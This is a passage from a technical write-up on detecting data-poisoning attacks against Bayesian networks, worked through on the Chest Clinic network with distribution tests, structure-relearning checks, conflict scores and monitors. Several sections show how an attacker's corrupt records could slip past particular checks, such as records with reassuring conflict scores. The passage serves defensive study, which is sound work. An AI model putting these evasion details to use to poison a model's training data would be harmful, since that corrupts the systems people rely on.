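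Daskalakis (2016), in *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing*, offers a guide. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is one minus the sum of √(p·q) over all possible records, where p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions assign to a record. It is zero only when they are identical. If two Bayesian networks share a graph, Daskalakis proves, the squared distance between them is at most the sum of the squared distances for each variable together with its parents:

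H²(P, Q) ≤ Σ H²(P for v and its parents, Q for v and its parents)

In the Chest Clinic network, eight small comparisons therefore cover every change that is consistent with the graph. The largest involve three variables (E with T and L, and D with B and E).

A poisoned batch can also create a dependence where the graph has no edge. The example with L and B does this, so it leaves all eight comparisons unchanged. To cover such cases, the defender can add one test for each of the 20 pairs of variables without an edge, stratified by a set of variables that separates the pair. In this network, sets of at most two variables are enough. The total is again 28 tests, so the level for each test stays at 0.0018. The test of A and E within strata of T is the best one for finding the seven records.

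The tests need little more than stored counts from the trusted data, and 448 numbers hold every three-variable table for the Chest Clinic network. Larger networks need many more:

| Variables | Pairs | Level for each pair | Sets of three | Level for each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 0.0018 | 56 | 0.00089 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.00026 | 1,140 | 0.000044 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.000041 | 19,600 | 0.0000026 |

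The correction makes an excess in a rare cell only slightly harder to detect than before. If a clean batch has one record in the cell on average, the count needed for significance rises from six at the 0.0018 level to nine at 0.0000026, because Poisson probabilities fall so quickly. A deficit in a rare cell can be impossible to detect even without the correction. A clean batch contains one traveller with tuberculosis on average, but 37% of clean batches contain none, so an empty cell is not suspicious.

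The number of parents matters more than the number of variables, since each extra yes/no parent doubles the number of strata and halves the average count in each. Averin and colleagues describe the same loss of power in independence tests as conditioning sets grow. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016) gives a method for comparing two unknown networks whose variables have a common order. Its sample requirement is 2^(2d/3) times a polynomial in the number of variables and the precision, where d is the largest number of parents. Going from one parent to ten multiplies the exponential part by 64. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) gives an algorithm that runs two local tests on every set of d + 1 variables, using the same samples throughout. The Chest Clinic network has 56 such sets, while a network of 50 variables with up to four parents each has more than two million.

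These methods guarantee detection of any change above a given size, wherever it occurs in the distribution, but the guarantee requires many records. Seven records in a batch of 2,000 shift its distribution by about 0.0035 in total variation, the largest difference in probability for any event. With constants and logarithmic factors omitted, Daskalakis's formula for networks on a common graph gives a requirement of about three million records to detect a change that small. The test on A, E and T can detect it with 2,000 because it checks only one nearly empty cell. With batches of this size, a defender can protect chosen parts of the distribution well, but not all of it.

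### Continuous measurements and tests the attacker knows

For measurements that follow a joint normal distribution, the means and covariances take the place of cell counts. Box's M test compares the covariance matrix S₁ of the n₁ trusted records with the matrix S₂ of the n₂ records in the batch, using their pooled matrix S:

M = (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ln|S| − (n₁ − 1) ln|S₁| − (n₂ − 1) ln|S₂|

The bars denote determinants. For p variables and large samples, M approximately follows a chi-square distribution with p(p + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, or 36 for eight variables. The test is very sensitive to non-normal data, so unpoisoned measurements with heavy tails can cause false alarms.

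Comparing precision matrices, the inverses of the covariance matrices, shows which edges have changed, because a zero in a precision matrix corresponds to a missing edge. The defender can compare partial correlations one pair at a time:

z = (artanh r₂ − artanh r₁) / √(1/(n₁ − k − 3) + 1/(n₂ − k − 3))

With eight variables, each partial correlation adjusts for the other six, so k is 6. If a partial correlation is 0.30 in 20,000 trusted records and 0.22 in a batch of 2,000, z is −3.65. After correction for testing 28 pairs, a batch fails if any z is beyond ±3.12, so this one fails. If a data set has fewer records than variables, its covariance matrix has no inverse and the defender needs a regularised estimate, which makes the distribution of z less certain.

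For single measurements, a test based on ranks does not assume that the data are normally distributed, but an attacker who knows which test the defender uses can design false data to pass it. Cheng and colleagues showed this with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values from one sample tend to rank above values from the other. They drew a million values from a normal distribution centred on zero and compared them with a million false values, all either −15 or 15. Half the false values ranked below nearly all the genuine ones and half ranked above, so the ranks balanced and the test found no significant difference (p = 0.99).

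The proposed remedy is to transform both samples with secret random polynomials before each test and combine the resulting p-values. In 1,000 simulations per setting, with samples of 50 and nine polynomials of degree four, the combined p-values stayed near zero for poisoned data, while clean data seemed little affected. When the false values are very far out, a polynomial of odd degree leaves them at opposite extremes and the test still fails, but one of even degree moves them to the same side, where the test can detect them. The standard form of Stouffer's method, which combines the p-values, also assumes that they are independent, but all nine come from the same samples.

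Chi-square tests on a complete table do not share this weakness, because they compare every cell. However, an attacker who knows which tables are tested can work around the tests. A defender could add randomly chosen strata and keep them secret, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this. They warn that secrecy is less effective if the attacker can use the model while it is still learning, because a change in the model's behaviour reveals that it accepted a poisoned record.

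## Relearning the network and comparing structures

The structure check relearns the network with a batch included to see whether the network changes, which can happen even when the batch looks ordinary and may not happen when its distribution is unusual. In the 2019 scheme, any change sends the batch to offline review.

The Chest Clinic figures below are again original calculations. They assume 20,000 trusted records and batches of 2,000, with counts equal to their expected values unless stated otherwise.

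### From spam filters to graphs

The check comes from a defence proposed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008). It was designed for SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the mail it receives. In a dictionary attack, a spammer sends messages that contain a whole dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks genuine mail. When attack messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter became useless to most users.

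The defence, "reject on negative impact", judges one message at a time:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing mail.
2. Train the filter on the 20, then train it again on the 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with five separate draws and average the results. If the harm is large, leave the message out of the training data.

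Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven kinds of dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified genuine messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values therefore caught every attack with no false alarms, though the test was small. The defence failed against focused attacks, which use the words of a particular message the victim is about to receive, such as a competitor's bid, because the message they affect is not in the validation set.

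Alsuwat and colleagues replaced the count of errors with a count of changed edges. This helps against narrow attacks because the defender compares every pair of variables and will notice a single false edge. However, data that improves the Bayesian network also fails the new test, since correcting an error in the reference model changes its structure. In the original test, a message that improved the spam filter would pass. They also changed the threshold. A threshold of zero would have caused false alarms even in the original experiment, because some ordinary spam did slight harm.

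Each message also had more influence in step 2 because the training set was small. One message among 21 is nearly 5% of the data, while seven corrupt records among 20,000 are 0.035%. A defender could recover some of this sensitivity by relearning from the batch and a random sample of 4,000 trusted records. Four corrupt records would then raise χ² for A and E given T to 4.4, above the threshold of 3.84. But the smaller sample also weakens the evidence for true edges. The statistic for A and T given E falls from 16.7 to 5.0, so sampling noise would often delete that edge.

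### The distance and a worked example

The 2019 distance adds up a cost for every pair of variables:

| Change in the relearned network | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Edge reversed, and the node it now points to has no other parent | 2 |
| Edge added or removed, and the node it points to has no other parent | 4 |
| Edge added, removed or reversed, and the relevant node has more than one parent | 8 |

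For a reversed edge, the relevant node is the one it points to after the reversal. The higher penalty is meant for changes that create or destroy a v-structure. Read literally, the published formula sums over ordered pairs and would count each change twice, but this doesn't matter when the threshold is zero.

Suppose the reference model is the true Chest Clinic network and an attacker adds the seven records that create a false edge between A and E. The relearned network gains the edge A → E and the v-structure A → E ← L. The other 27 pairs of nodes are unchanged and add no penalty. E now has three parents, so the new edge adds a penalty of 8, and the batch goes to offline review.

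In the 2019 experiments, the check detected the one-step attacks. This result was almost guaranteed, because an attack counted as successful when it changed the network, and the check flags every change. Alsuwat and colleagues don't report how often clean batches also change the network, which would be a more informative test. In one encouraging comparison, the PC algorithm learned the same network from 12,000 clean records as from the full 20,000.

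### Where the costs go wrong

The paper states that a reversal costing 2 changes the Markov equivalence class even though it creates no v-structure. That is wrong if the reversal also destroys none. The number of parents is also an unreliable sign of a v-structure, because an edge may join the parents. These examples apply the published costs to parts of the Chest Clinic network:

| Change | Cost | Effect on v-structures | Does the class change? |
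|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse A → T | 2 | none | no |
| Reverse B → D when B also points to S | 2 | destroys B → D ← E | yes |
| Add L → T when T has no other parent | 4 | destroys T → E ← L | yes |
| Add D → S to the chain D → B → S | 8 | none | yes |

Reversing B → D is the same change that separated the 2019 reference model from the true network. It removes a v-structure, but the rule penalizes it no more than the harmless reversal of A → T, because the penalty depends only on the node the edge points to after the reversal.

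Incorrect costs matter little while the threshold is zero, because distances of 2 and 8 both exceed it. They matter when a defender uses the distance to decide which batch to review first, or raises the threshold to reduce false alarms. Harmless reversals cause false alarms even at a threshold of zero. If a program picked one of the six graphs in the Chest Clinic equivalence class uniformly at random each time it learned the network, five out of six clean batches would appear to change the structure.

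### Comparing equivalence classes

A defender can avoid both faults by comparing equivalence classes instead of single graphs. For each learned network, they keep the direction of an edge only if it is the same in every graph of the class, and leave the other edges undirected. They then count the pairs of variables whose connection differs between the two results. A connection can be absent, undirected, or directed either way. Reversing A → T now gives a distance of zero, because the edge between A and T is undirected in both results. The false edge A → E gives a distance of one.

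This count is a version of the structural Hamming distance, which *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) describes as the number of edge additions, deletions or reversals needed to turn one graph into another. The bnlearn software has one function that computes the distance and another that counts the edges two networks share and those found in only one of them, both documented in *Comparing Bayesian network structures*.

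One false edge can change the directions of others, so the distance may exceed one. Suppose an attacker creates an edge between T and L. A and L are independent without conditioning, so the PC algorithm would orient the edges as A → T ← L. S and T are also independent, so it would also orient them as S → L ← T. These two patterns require opposite directions for the new edge, and the result depends on how the program resolves the conflict. The defender should therefore learn both networks with the same program, settings and order of variables.

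The structural Hamming distance weights all edges equally, regardless of their importance. Deleting A – T counts as one change but cuts A off from T, E, X and D. *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs* proposes distances that compare which variables each graph separates, which edge counts do not always reflect. Such a distance would help a defender rank batches for review.

Distances between causal effects are less suitable for detection because a network with a superfluous edge can still give the correct effect of every intervention. bnlearn's *Comparing causal networks* describes sid(), a function that compares networks as causal models, and gives an example in which the learned network has an extra edge but sid() returns zero. It would also return zero for the false edge A → E if all other edges kept their directions.

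### How clean batches change the network

Comparing classes does not prevent false alarms from tests that lie close to the critical value. Consider two yes/no variables that really are independent, and let z be the square root of χ², with a sign that shows whether the variables occur together more or less often than expected. When a batch of M records joins N trusted records, the new value is approximately

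z(merged) ≈ √(N / (N + M)) · z(trusted) + √(M / (N + M)) · z(batch)

For a clean batch, z(batch) varies around zero with a standard deviation of one. The trusted value therefore largely determines whether the merged statistic crosses 3.84:

| χ² in the trusted data | Chance that a clean batch raises it above 3.84 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.04% |
| 2.0 | 2% |
| 3.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 | 28% |

The chance of a false edge is lower than this, because the edge must pass every test. True edges are easier to lose, since one failed test removes them.

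The edge A – T is an example. The expected number of travellers with tuberculosis in the trusted data is ten, but 13% of samples contain six or fewer. Suppose there are six, plus twelve travellers with lung cancer but not tuberculosis, and all other counts equal their expected values. The statistic for A and T given E is then 4.2, and the algorithm keeps the edge. If a clean batch contains no traveller with tuberculosis and at least one with lung cancer alone, the statistic drops to 3.65 or less, so the algorithm removes the edge and the scheme sends the batch to offline review. This happens with about a quarter of clean batches.

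### Calibrating the check

In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) studied the related problem of judging whether a given graph fits a data set. They argue that a raw count of conflicts between graph and data means little without a baseline, and that expecting zero conflicts is unrealistic. For example, the Chest Clinic network implies 30 independences between a variable and a non-descendant, given the variable's parents. If each test wrongly rejected independence 5% of the time, clean data would still produce 1.5 conflicts on average. Eulig and colleagues add that the real error rate can differ from the nominal 5% and tends to increase with the number of conditioning variables.

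A defender can build a baseline for the structure check by simulation. The procedure here is an original proposal that nobody has yet tested on poisoned data:

1. Estimate the reference model's probability tables from the trusted data.
2. Simulate a clean batch of the same size as the real one.
3. Add it to the actual trusted data and relearn the network.
4. Record which pairs of variables changed between the two equivalence classes.
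5. Repeat this 10,000 times, then compare the real batch with the results.

If the threshold is the total distance that only 5% of simulated batches exceed, the check could miss the attacks it is meant to find. For example, if 16% of clean batches changed one pair and 4% changed more, the threshold would be one, and the check would accept every batch with that distance, including the batch that creates A → E.

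Calibrating each pair separately is better. With 28 pairs, the defender would flag a change that occurs in fewer than 0.18% of simulations, which keeps the overall false alarm rate near or below 5%. This requires many simulations, because an event with that probability would occur about 18 times in 10,000 simulations but only about twice in 1,000.

Simulated batches also inherit the reference model's mistakes. If the model lacks a true edge, the simulated records will lack that dependence, so the simulations will underestimate how often relearning on real data would add the edge. To check for this, the defender can remove 2,000 trusted records at random, learn a network from the remaining 18,000, and treat the removed records as a new batch. This check uses real data but, like the simulation, assumes that future batches come from the same population. A clinic with an unusual mix of patients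 would still cause more false alarms than either method predicts.

Calibration leaves some edges unprotected. In the example above, A – T disappears in about a quarter of clean batches, so its loss would no longer trigger a review, and an attacker could delete it with very few records. The defender has to protect such edges another way, such as with a distribution test on the relevant counts, or treat them as uncertain and avoid relying on them. Methods that limit the rate of false edges do not solve this. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) points out that they offer no such control over missing edges or edge directions.

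### Test margins and edge frequencies

The structure check discards information by reducing each test to a yes or no. Suppose a batch of 2,000 records includes six corrupt records of travellers who have E = yes but no tuberculosis. The merged statistic for A and E given T is 2.8, so the network does not change and the distance is zero. A seventh corrupt record raises the statistic to 3.839, just below the critical value of 3.841, and an eighth pushes it above. Seven are enough when added to the trusted data alone, but the clean records in the batch slightly dilute their effect.

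A defender who tracks the margin, the gap between a statistic and its critical value, would notice the six. The stratified distribution test would detect the same excess, but the margin also shows how close the batch comes to changing the network.

For each of the 28 pairs, the defender can store the margin of the test that decides whether the edge is present, and compare how that margin moves with how it moves in the simulated clean batches.

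Bootstrapping gives a similar measure for the whole learning procedure. The defender samples the existing records with replacement to make a new data set of the same size, relearns the network, and repeats this several hundred times. The frequency of an edge is the share of these networks that contain it. In the fragile sample described above, A – T would appear in only a little over half of them, although the network learned from the original records includes it.

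The defender can calculate these frequencies with and without the batch. If the test given T were the only one, the six corrupt records would raise the frequency of A – E from about 5% to about 40%. Its actual frequency would be lower, because the edge must also pass the other tests. Bootstrapping takes little computation for eight variables, but relearning a large network hundreds of times for each batch may not be practical.

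Alzahrani and colleagues also use a graded measure. They relearn the network from the trusted and new data with PC-stable, a variant of the PC algorithm, but compare the peak heights of their Beta distributions instead of using the 2019 distance. These heights grow roughly with the square root of the number of records, so adding 2,000 clean records to 20,000 raises them by about 5%. This method therefore needs a baseline too.

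### A federated proposal and tests of a given graph

*Data poisoning attacks detection* (Alsuwat, 2023) proposes combining the PC algorithm with federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Clinics that cannot share patient records could use this arrangement. However, the abstract gives no detection rate. It describes adding adversarial neurons to a neural network and claims that the approach gets past defences with a high rate of attack success. This result is for an attack on neural networks, so it is not evidence that the combination detects poisoned data for a Bayesian network.

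A graph's fit to the data can also be tested without learning a second graph. Eulig and colleagues count the independences that the graph implies but tests on the data reject. They then shuffle the variable names on the graph many times and repeat the count each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more conflicts than the original. If it is above the chosen significance level, the graph fits no better than chance and is considered falsified. Before running the test, they check that few shuffled graphs are equivalent to the original, since otherwise the comparison would reveal little.

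This test is not sensitive enough to detect a typical poisoned batch. An attack that creates one false edge may add only one or two conflicts to the 30 independences of the Chest Clinic graph, while a graph with shuffled names would usually have many more, so both the original and poisoned networks would pass the test. It is more useful for checking, before any batches arrive, that the reference model is a reasonable baseline.

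Orchard and colleagues describe earlier work that checks for internal contradictions by running a learning algorithm on different subsets of the variables and testing whether the resulting graphs are compatible. Incompatible graphs can indicate a violated assumption, but sampling errors can also produce them, so a defender would again need a baseline from clean data.

Orchard and colleagues' tests can reject a graph using a single outlier. They rely on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If a graph implies that a nearly normal value caused an extremely unusual one, the graph is probably wrong. The tests control the false-positive rate, but they assume continuous measurements, so they do not apply directly to yes/no variables. They also require the analyst to know which variables the outlier started from, or at least the maximum number of such variables. The false-positive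 guarantee does not hold if the analyst chose the record because it looked anomalous, which is how a defender would usually find one.

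## Scoring single records against the trusted model

When a batch leaves the graph unchanged, the second layer of the 2019 scheme gives each of its records a conflict score, which compares the record's probability under the reference model with the probability it would have if all the variables were independent. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues introduced the score in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (1990), long before the research on poisoning, to warn users of expert systems about suspicious evidence. They built it into HUGIN, the program later used for the poisoning experiments.

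The Chest Clinic figures below are original calculations from the network's probability tables, with the true network as the reference model and batches of 2,000 records.

### Faulty evidence or a rare case

Jensen and colleagues started from the idea that findings from one coherent case should support each other. Their joint probability should then exceed the product of their separate probabilities. The conflict score measures how far a record departs from this:

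conf(v₁, …, vₙ) = log₂ [ P(v₁) · … · P(vₙ) / P(v₁, …, vₙ) ]

A score of zero means the record is as probable as it would be under independence. A score of 3 bits means it would be eight times as probable under independence, which counts as conflict.

Their example is a burglar alarm that earthquakes can also set off. The owner installs a seismometer, and the alarm later rings while the seismometer shows no vibration, although a burglar or an earthquake should produce some. The two findings score 4.5 bits. In a more practical test, they asked the builder of MUNIN, a medical diagnostic system, for a complete set of normal findings for one muscle. The set scored 23.3. The builder then realised that he had given one value as 200 microvolts instead of 540, and the corrected set scored −1.5.

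A positive score does not show that a finding is wrong, because a genuine but rare case can also produce one. In the alarm example, a flood might have set off the alarm without shaking the house. Jensen and colleagues give a test for such explanations. A hypothesis H explains the conflict away if

log₂ [ P(H | findings) / P(H) ] > conf(findings)

For the flood, the left side is 5.6, which exceeds 4.5. Checking matters because one flawed test result can completely mislead a diagnosis (Kjærulff, 2005, *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*).

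This test is little help against poisoning because it needs a hypothesis about something unobserved. The records in the 2019 scheme are complete, so the network has no unobserved variable that could explain a conflict. A reviewer would have to look outside the network for an explanation, for instance by asking whether a breathless patient with no other findings has asthma.

### What the second layer does

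For each record, the defender computes its probability under the reference model by multiplying eight table entries. The defender sends a record to offline review if this probability is zero or the conflict score is positive, and adds the other records to the trusted data.

The rule about zero stops the version of the attack on A – E whose records have E = yes but neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer. On larger networks the same rule can reject clean records, because a combination that is missing from the trusted data by chance gets an estimated probability of zero unless the defender smooths the tables.

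Alsuwat and colleagues report that this layer found conflicting records in long-duration attacks that the structure check had missed. They say they ran more than 200 experiments on such attacks. In their example, the attack creates an edge between dyspnoea and smoking. They plot each record's score and treat records that score above zero as conflicting. Finding such records in a poisoned batch is informative only if clean batches contain few of them.

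### About 300 false alarms in a clean batch

Clean batches contain many. Adding up the probabilities of all records with positive scores gives 15.0%, or about 300 in a batch of 2,000. Nearly all of them are patients with neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer:

| Record | Score (bits) | Expected in a clean batch |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker with bronchitis but no dyspnoea | +1.0 | 102 |
| Non-smoker whose only finding is dyspnoea | +1.5 | 65 |
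| Non-smoker with bronchitis but no dyspnoea | +1.8 | 56 |
| Smoker whose only finding is dyspnoea | +2.5 | 34 |
| Smoker whose only finding is an abnormal X-ray | +0.9 | 16 |
| Non-smoker with bronchitis, dyspnoea and an abnormal X-ray | +0.7 | 12 |
| All other records with positive scores | above 0 | 15 |

These patients are ordinary. The record of a non-smoker with only dyspnoea and A = no is the sixth most common of the 128 possible records, with a probability of 3.2%. It scores +1.5 because its probability would be even higher, 9.2%, if the variables were independent. About 31 more records per batch, from non-smokers whose only finding is an abnormal X-ray, score about −0.05. A small error in an estimated table could push all of them above zero too.

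The average score of clean records is nevertheless negative, at −1.07 bits. The average is below zero for any network with at least one real dependence, because it equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and a model in which all variables are independent. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is positive whenever they do. But a large minority of clean records can score above zero. If bronchitis causes dyspnoea in 80% of the patients who have it, the other 20% go against the association.

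In *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023) point out that when the score compares an AI system's output with its inputs, a value above the zero threshold indicates only that the inputs have made the output less probable. Whether that is reason enough to flag the output may depend on the application.

These false alarms make the published detection hard to interpret. In the attack on dyspnoea and smoking, the most effective corrupt records are those of smokers with dyspnoea but no bronchitis. By the square-root rule, they raise χ² for the two variables, given B and E, about a hundred times as much as the same number of records of smokers with bronchitis would. If nothing else in them is unusual, they score +2.5, so the second layer flags them. But 67 corrupt records spread over four batches add only about 17 flagged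 records to each, while the number of false alarms in a clean batch typically varies by 16 in either direction. The reviewer would receive about 317 records per batch instead of 300, including 34 from genuine patients that are identical to the corrupt ones.

### What happens if the flagged records are lost

If nobody has time to review 300 flagged records per batch, flagging them has the same effect on the trusted data as deleting them. The filter removes patients who go against the model's associations, which biases the trusted data toward those associations.

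Among clean patients with neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer, the filter removes everyone with bronchitis who can breathe normally and everyone without bronchitis who cannot. In the records that remain, bronchitis determines dyspnoea completely. Suppose a defender starts with 20,000 trusted records and adds ten clean batches filtered in this way. Within this group, the estimated probabilities of dyspnoea change as follows:

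| Patients with neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer | True probability of dyspnoea | After one filtered batch | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| With bronchitis | 80% | 81.5% | 89% |
| Without bronchitis | 10% | 9.2% | 5% |

The error reinforces itself, because a stronger association makes the exceptions look more suspicious. After ten batches, the lower estimate of dyspnoea among patients without bronchitis would add about 0.9 bits to the score of a non-smoker with only dyspnoea. A defender who later found that such patients had almost vanished from the trusted data might suspect poisoning, although no attacker was involved.

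### Harmful records with reassuring scores

For example, a record might describe a smoker who has visited Asia and has lung cancer, bronchitis, dyspnoea and an abnormal X-ray, but not tuberculosis. It adds one patient to the cell that the attack on A – E needs to fill, but the layer treats it as exceptionally coherent because it scores −9.4 bits, compared with −1.07 for an average clean record.

The score is a sum of one term for each variable, log₂ [P(value) / P(value | parents)], which shows where the −9.4 comes from. The last column is for the same patient with a normal X-ray:

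| Entry | Overall probability | Probability given parents | Term, abnormal X-ray | Term, normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = yes, S = yes | no parents | no parents | 0 | 0 |
| T = no | 0.990 | 0.95 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| L = yes | 0.055 | 0.10 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| B = yes | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| E = yes | 0.065 | 1 | −3.95 | −3.95 |
| X | 0.110 or 0.890 | 0.98 or 0.02 | −3.15 | +5.48 |
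| D = yes | 0.436 | 0.90 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| Total | | | −9.4 | −0.7 |

Records with a normal X-ray are the more worrying case, because seven are enough to create the edge and the second layer accepts all seven. Their other entries still bring the total below zero. With abnormal X-rays, an attacker would need about 16 records to pass the test given T and X. Both versions work only if the program skips tests in which one variable is constant.

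The masking is a general property of the score. Nielsen and Jensen (2006), in *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants*, prove that if a record's findings are split into two groups, its conflict is the sum of the conflict within each group and the conflict between them. Strong agreement within the groups can therefore outweigh a disagreement between them. They saw this in simulated data from an oil production facility, where large faults in the pumps and the cooling system made the score jump clearly but left it negative throughout, so a threshold of zero would have missed every fault.

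Removing the mask does not solve the problem for the record that scores −9.4. The three entries that matter most to the attack, A = yes, T = no and E = yes, score +0.30 on their own. But a lung-cancer patient who has never been to Asia scores +0.24 on the same three variables, and every clean batch contains about 108 such patients. The visit to Asia adds only 0.06 bits. The model treats travel and lung cancer as independent, so one patient with both is not evidence against the model.

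### Better thresholds, and what they miss

A defender can reduce the false alarms by replacing the threshold of zero with one based on the scores of simulated clean records. A computer can generate 100,000 records from the reference model and score them in seconds, since each score needs only one table entry and one overall probability per variable. With a threshold of 2.5 bits, 0.44% of clean records still trigger false alarms, or about nine per batch.

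Nielsen and Jensen recommend basing the threshold on scores observed during normal operation, and their data from a coal-fired power plant support this. In one recording, the score averaged about −20 during normal operation and became positive when a pipe carrying coal clogged. In another, wet coal made the plant hard to regulate, and the score averaged −7.4. The engineers considered that state unusual but not faulty, and a threshold of zero would have missed it.

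Jensen and colleagues left open how to interpret a particular positive value, but the formula gives a partial answer. If the reference model is correct, the ratio inside the logarithm averages at most one across clean records, so at most a fraction 2⁻ˢ of them can score s bits or more. A threshold of 2.5 bits therefore guarantees a false alarm rate below 18% on any network. The true rate in the Chest Clinic network is 40 times lower than this bound, so it is worth estimating the rate by simulation.

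The higher threshold misses the records that did most to create the edge between dyspnoea and smoking. These records describe smokers whose only finding is dyspnoea, and they score 2.46 bits unless the patient has visited Asia.

A defender can also measure a record's rarity instead of its conflict. The surprise index of a record is the total probability of all records that are no more probable than it is. Jensen and colleagues rejected this measure because the number of records in the sum grows exponentially with the number of variables. The sum is feasible for eight variables, and on larger networks a defender can estimate the index from simulated records. The record that scores −9.4 has an index of 0.27%, so a threshold of 0.3% would flag it, along with only about five clean records per batch.

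Those five include every genuine traveller with tuberculosis. An average batch has only one such patient, but these patients are the entire evidence for the edge A – T, so discarding them would help an attacker who wants to remove that edge. Filtering by the conflict score keeps them, despite the score's faults, because tuberculosis, E and an abnormal X-ray support each other.

### Scores for each variable

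Another way to avoid masking is to judge each entry separately. The simplest version flags a record if any entry has a probability of 2% or less given its parents. A and S should be exempt, since an honest clinic may see a different mix of patients. This rule flags about 32 clean records per batch, mostly patients with tuberculosis who have not been to Asia and non-smokers with lung cancer. It catches the traveller with a normal X-ray but misses the one with an abnormal X-ray. That record's least probable entry, apart from A and S, is lung cancer in a smoker, at 10%.

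| Rule | Clean records flagged per batch | Smoker with only dyspnoea | Traveller with lung cancer, abnormal X-ray | The same traveller, normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict above 0 | 300 | flagged | missed | missed |
| Conflict above 2.5 bits | 9 | missed | missed | missed |
| Surprise index of 0.3% or less | 5 | missed | flagged | flagged |
| Any entry at 2% or less given its parents | 32 | missed | missed | flagged |

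A more thorough version compares each entry with all the others, not just its parents. Nielsen and Jensen use log₂ [P(x) / P(x | all other entries)] to trace a conflict to its source. They remove the worst reading and repeat until the score falls below the threshold. Onnes and colleagues get the same form by subtracting the conflict among a system's inputs from the total, which leaves only the conflict between inputs and output. The calculation needs little computation for complete records because it involves only a variable's parents, its children and the children's other parents. For the traveller with a normal X-ray, the X-ray now scores +5.5, so it is no longer hidden. For the traveller with an abnormal X-ray, the visit to Asia still scores only +0.06.

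### Monitors for nodes and parent values

Some errors in a batch become visible only when many records deviate in the same way. Cowell, Dawid and Spiegelhalter (1993) argued in *Sequential model criticism in probabilistic expert systems* that a network's initial structure and probabilities need checking against its predictions as real cases accumulate. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) present diagnostics for conflicts between data and a model's initial specification in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*. These diagnostics were meant to find experts' mistakes, but they can also compare an incoming batch with the trusted data.

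Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021), in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*, describe software that computes them. For each record i, let pᵢ be the predicted distribution of a variable. The surprise at the observed value is Sᵢ = −log pᵢ(observed value). Its expected value Eᵢ and variance Vᵢ follow from the same distribution, and the monitor is

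Z = (Σ Sᵢ − Σ Eᵢ) / √(Σ Vᵢ)

If the model is adequate and there are enough records, Z follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 suggests a poor fit. The package offers three versions:

- The marginal node monitor predicts a variable without using the rest of the record.
- The conditional node monitor predicts it from all the other entries.
- The parent–child monitor uses only records with one particular combination of parent values, and predicts the variable from the earlier records in that group.

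Leonelli and colleagues applied marginal and parent–child monitors to 392 medical records with nine yes/no variables. The marginal monitor for the diabetes test result went outside its limits after about 300 records. They then used the parent–child monitors to trace the problem to patients with low glucose and a high body mass index.

For a yes/no variable with a fixed predicted probability p, the parent–child monitor has a simple form. If y of n records have "yes", the total surprise exceeds its expected value by (y − np) · log[(1 − p)/p]. The same logarithm appears in the denominator and cancels, apart from its sign, which leaves

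Z = ± (y − np) / √(np(1 − p))

The monitor is therefore a standardised count, closely related to the chi-square test of the same cell. For the earlier batch with lung cancer in 50 smokers instead of 100, Z is −5.3. It is negative because fewer smokers have the rare disease, which makes the batch less surprising than a clean one. A defender who looked only for large positive values would miss the attack. When p is exactly 0.5, as it is for smoking in this network, both values are equally surprising and the monitor cannot detect any change.

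Parent–child monitors take little compute because they need only counts. Their main drawback is false alarms. The Chest Clinic tables have 18 rows, of which the four for E are deterministic and the one for S cannot detect a change. Applying the limit of 1.96 to each of the remaining 13 would flag about half of all clean batches. The Bonferroni correction raises the limit to 2.9, and would raise it to 3.5 for the 114 rows of CHILD, the 20-variable network for congenital heart disease that Spiegelhalter and colleagues use as their example. The normal approximation is also unreliable for rare groups, such as the 20 travellers in a batch.

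Conditional node monitors take more computation, because the program must calculate a new prediction for every record. *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* (Wilkerson and Smith, 2019) does this by leaving out one variable, entering all the other values into gRain, and querying the missing one. All three versions also depend on the order of the records if the model keeps learning while it scores them. Leonelli and colleagues warn that early predictions may fail simply because the model has seen too little data. A defender can avoid both problems by taking the predictions from the trusted data and keeping them fixed while judging a batch.

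The monitors detect the attack that creates A – E when the corrupt travellers have normal X-rays, but do badly when the X-rays are abnormal. With seven corrupt travellers and normal X-rays, the batch contains about ten normal X-rays among 137 patients with E = yes, where fewer than three would be expected. Z for that row is 4.2, well above the corrected limit. With abnormal X-rays, even 16 corrupt records leave lung cancer among smokers at 116 cases against 102 expected, and Z is 1.5. The conditional monitor for A responds to the extra travellers, but reaches only 1.6 with seven of them. No table in the network gives the rate of lung cancer among travellers, so no parent–child monitor checks it.

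## Tracking evidence across batches to catch slow poisoning

In long-duration poisoning, the attacker spreads the corrupt records so thinly that every batch can pass the earlier checks, so the defender has to combine evidence across batches. The calculations below are original except where a source is named. They use the Chest Clinic probability tables, batches of 2,000 records and, unless stated otherwise, the 2019 set-up of 12,000 trusted records followed by four batches.

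### Alarms that come on a clean batch

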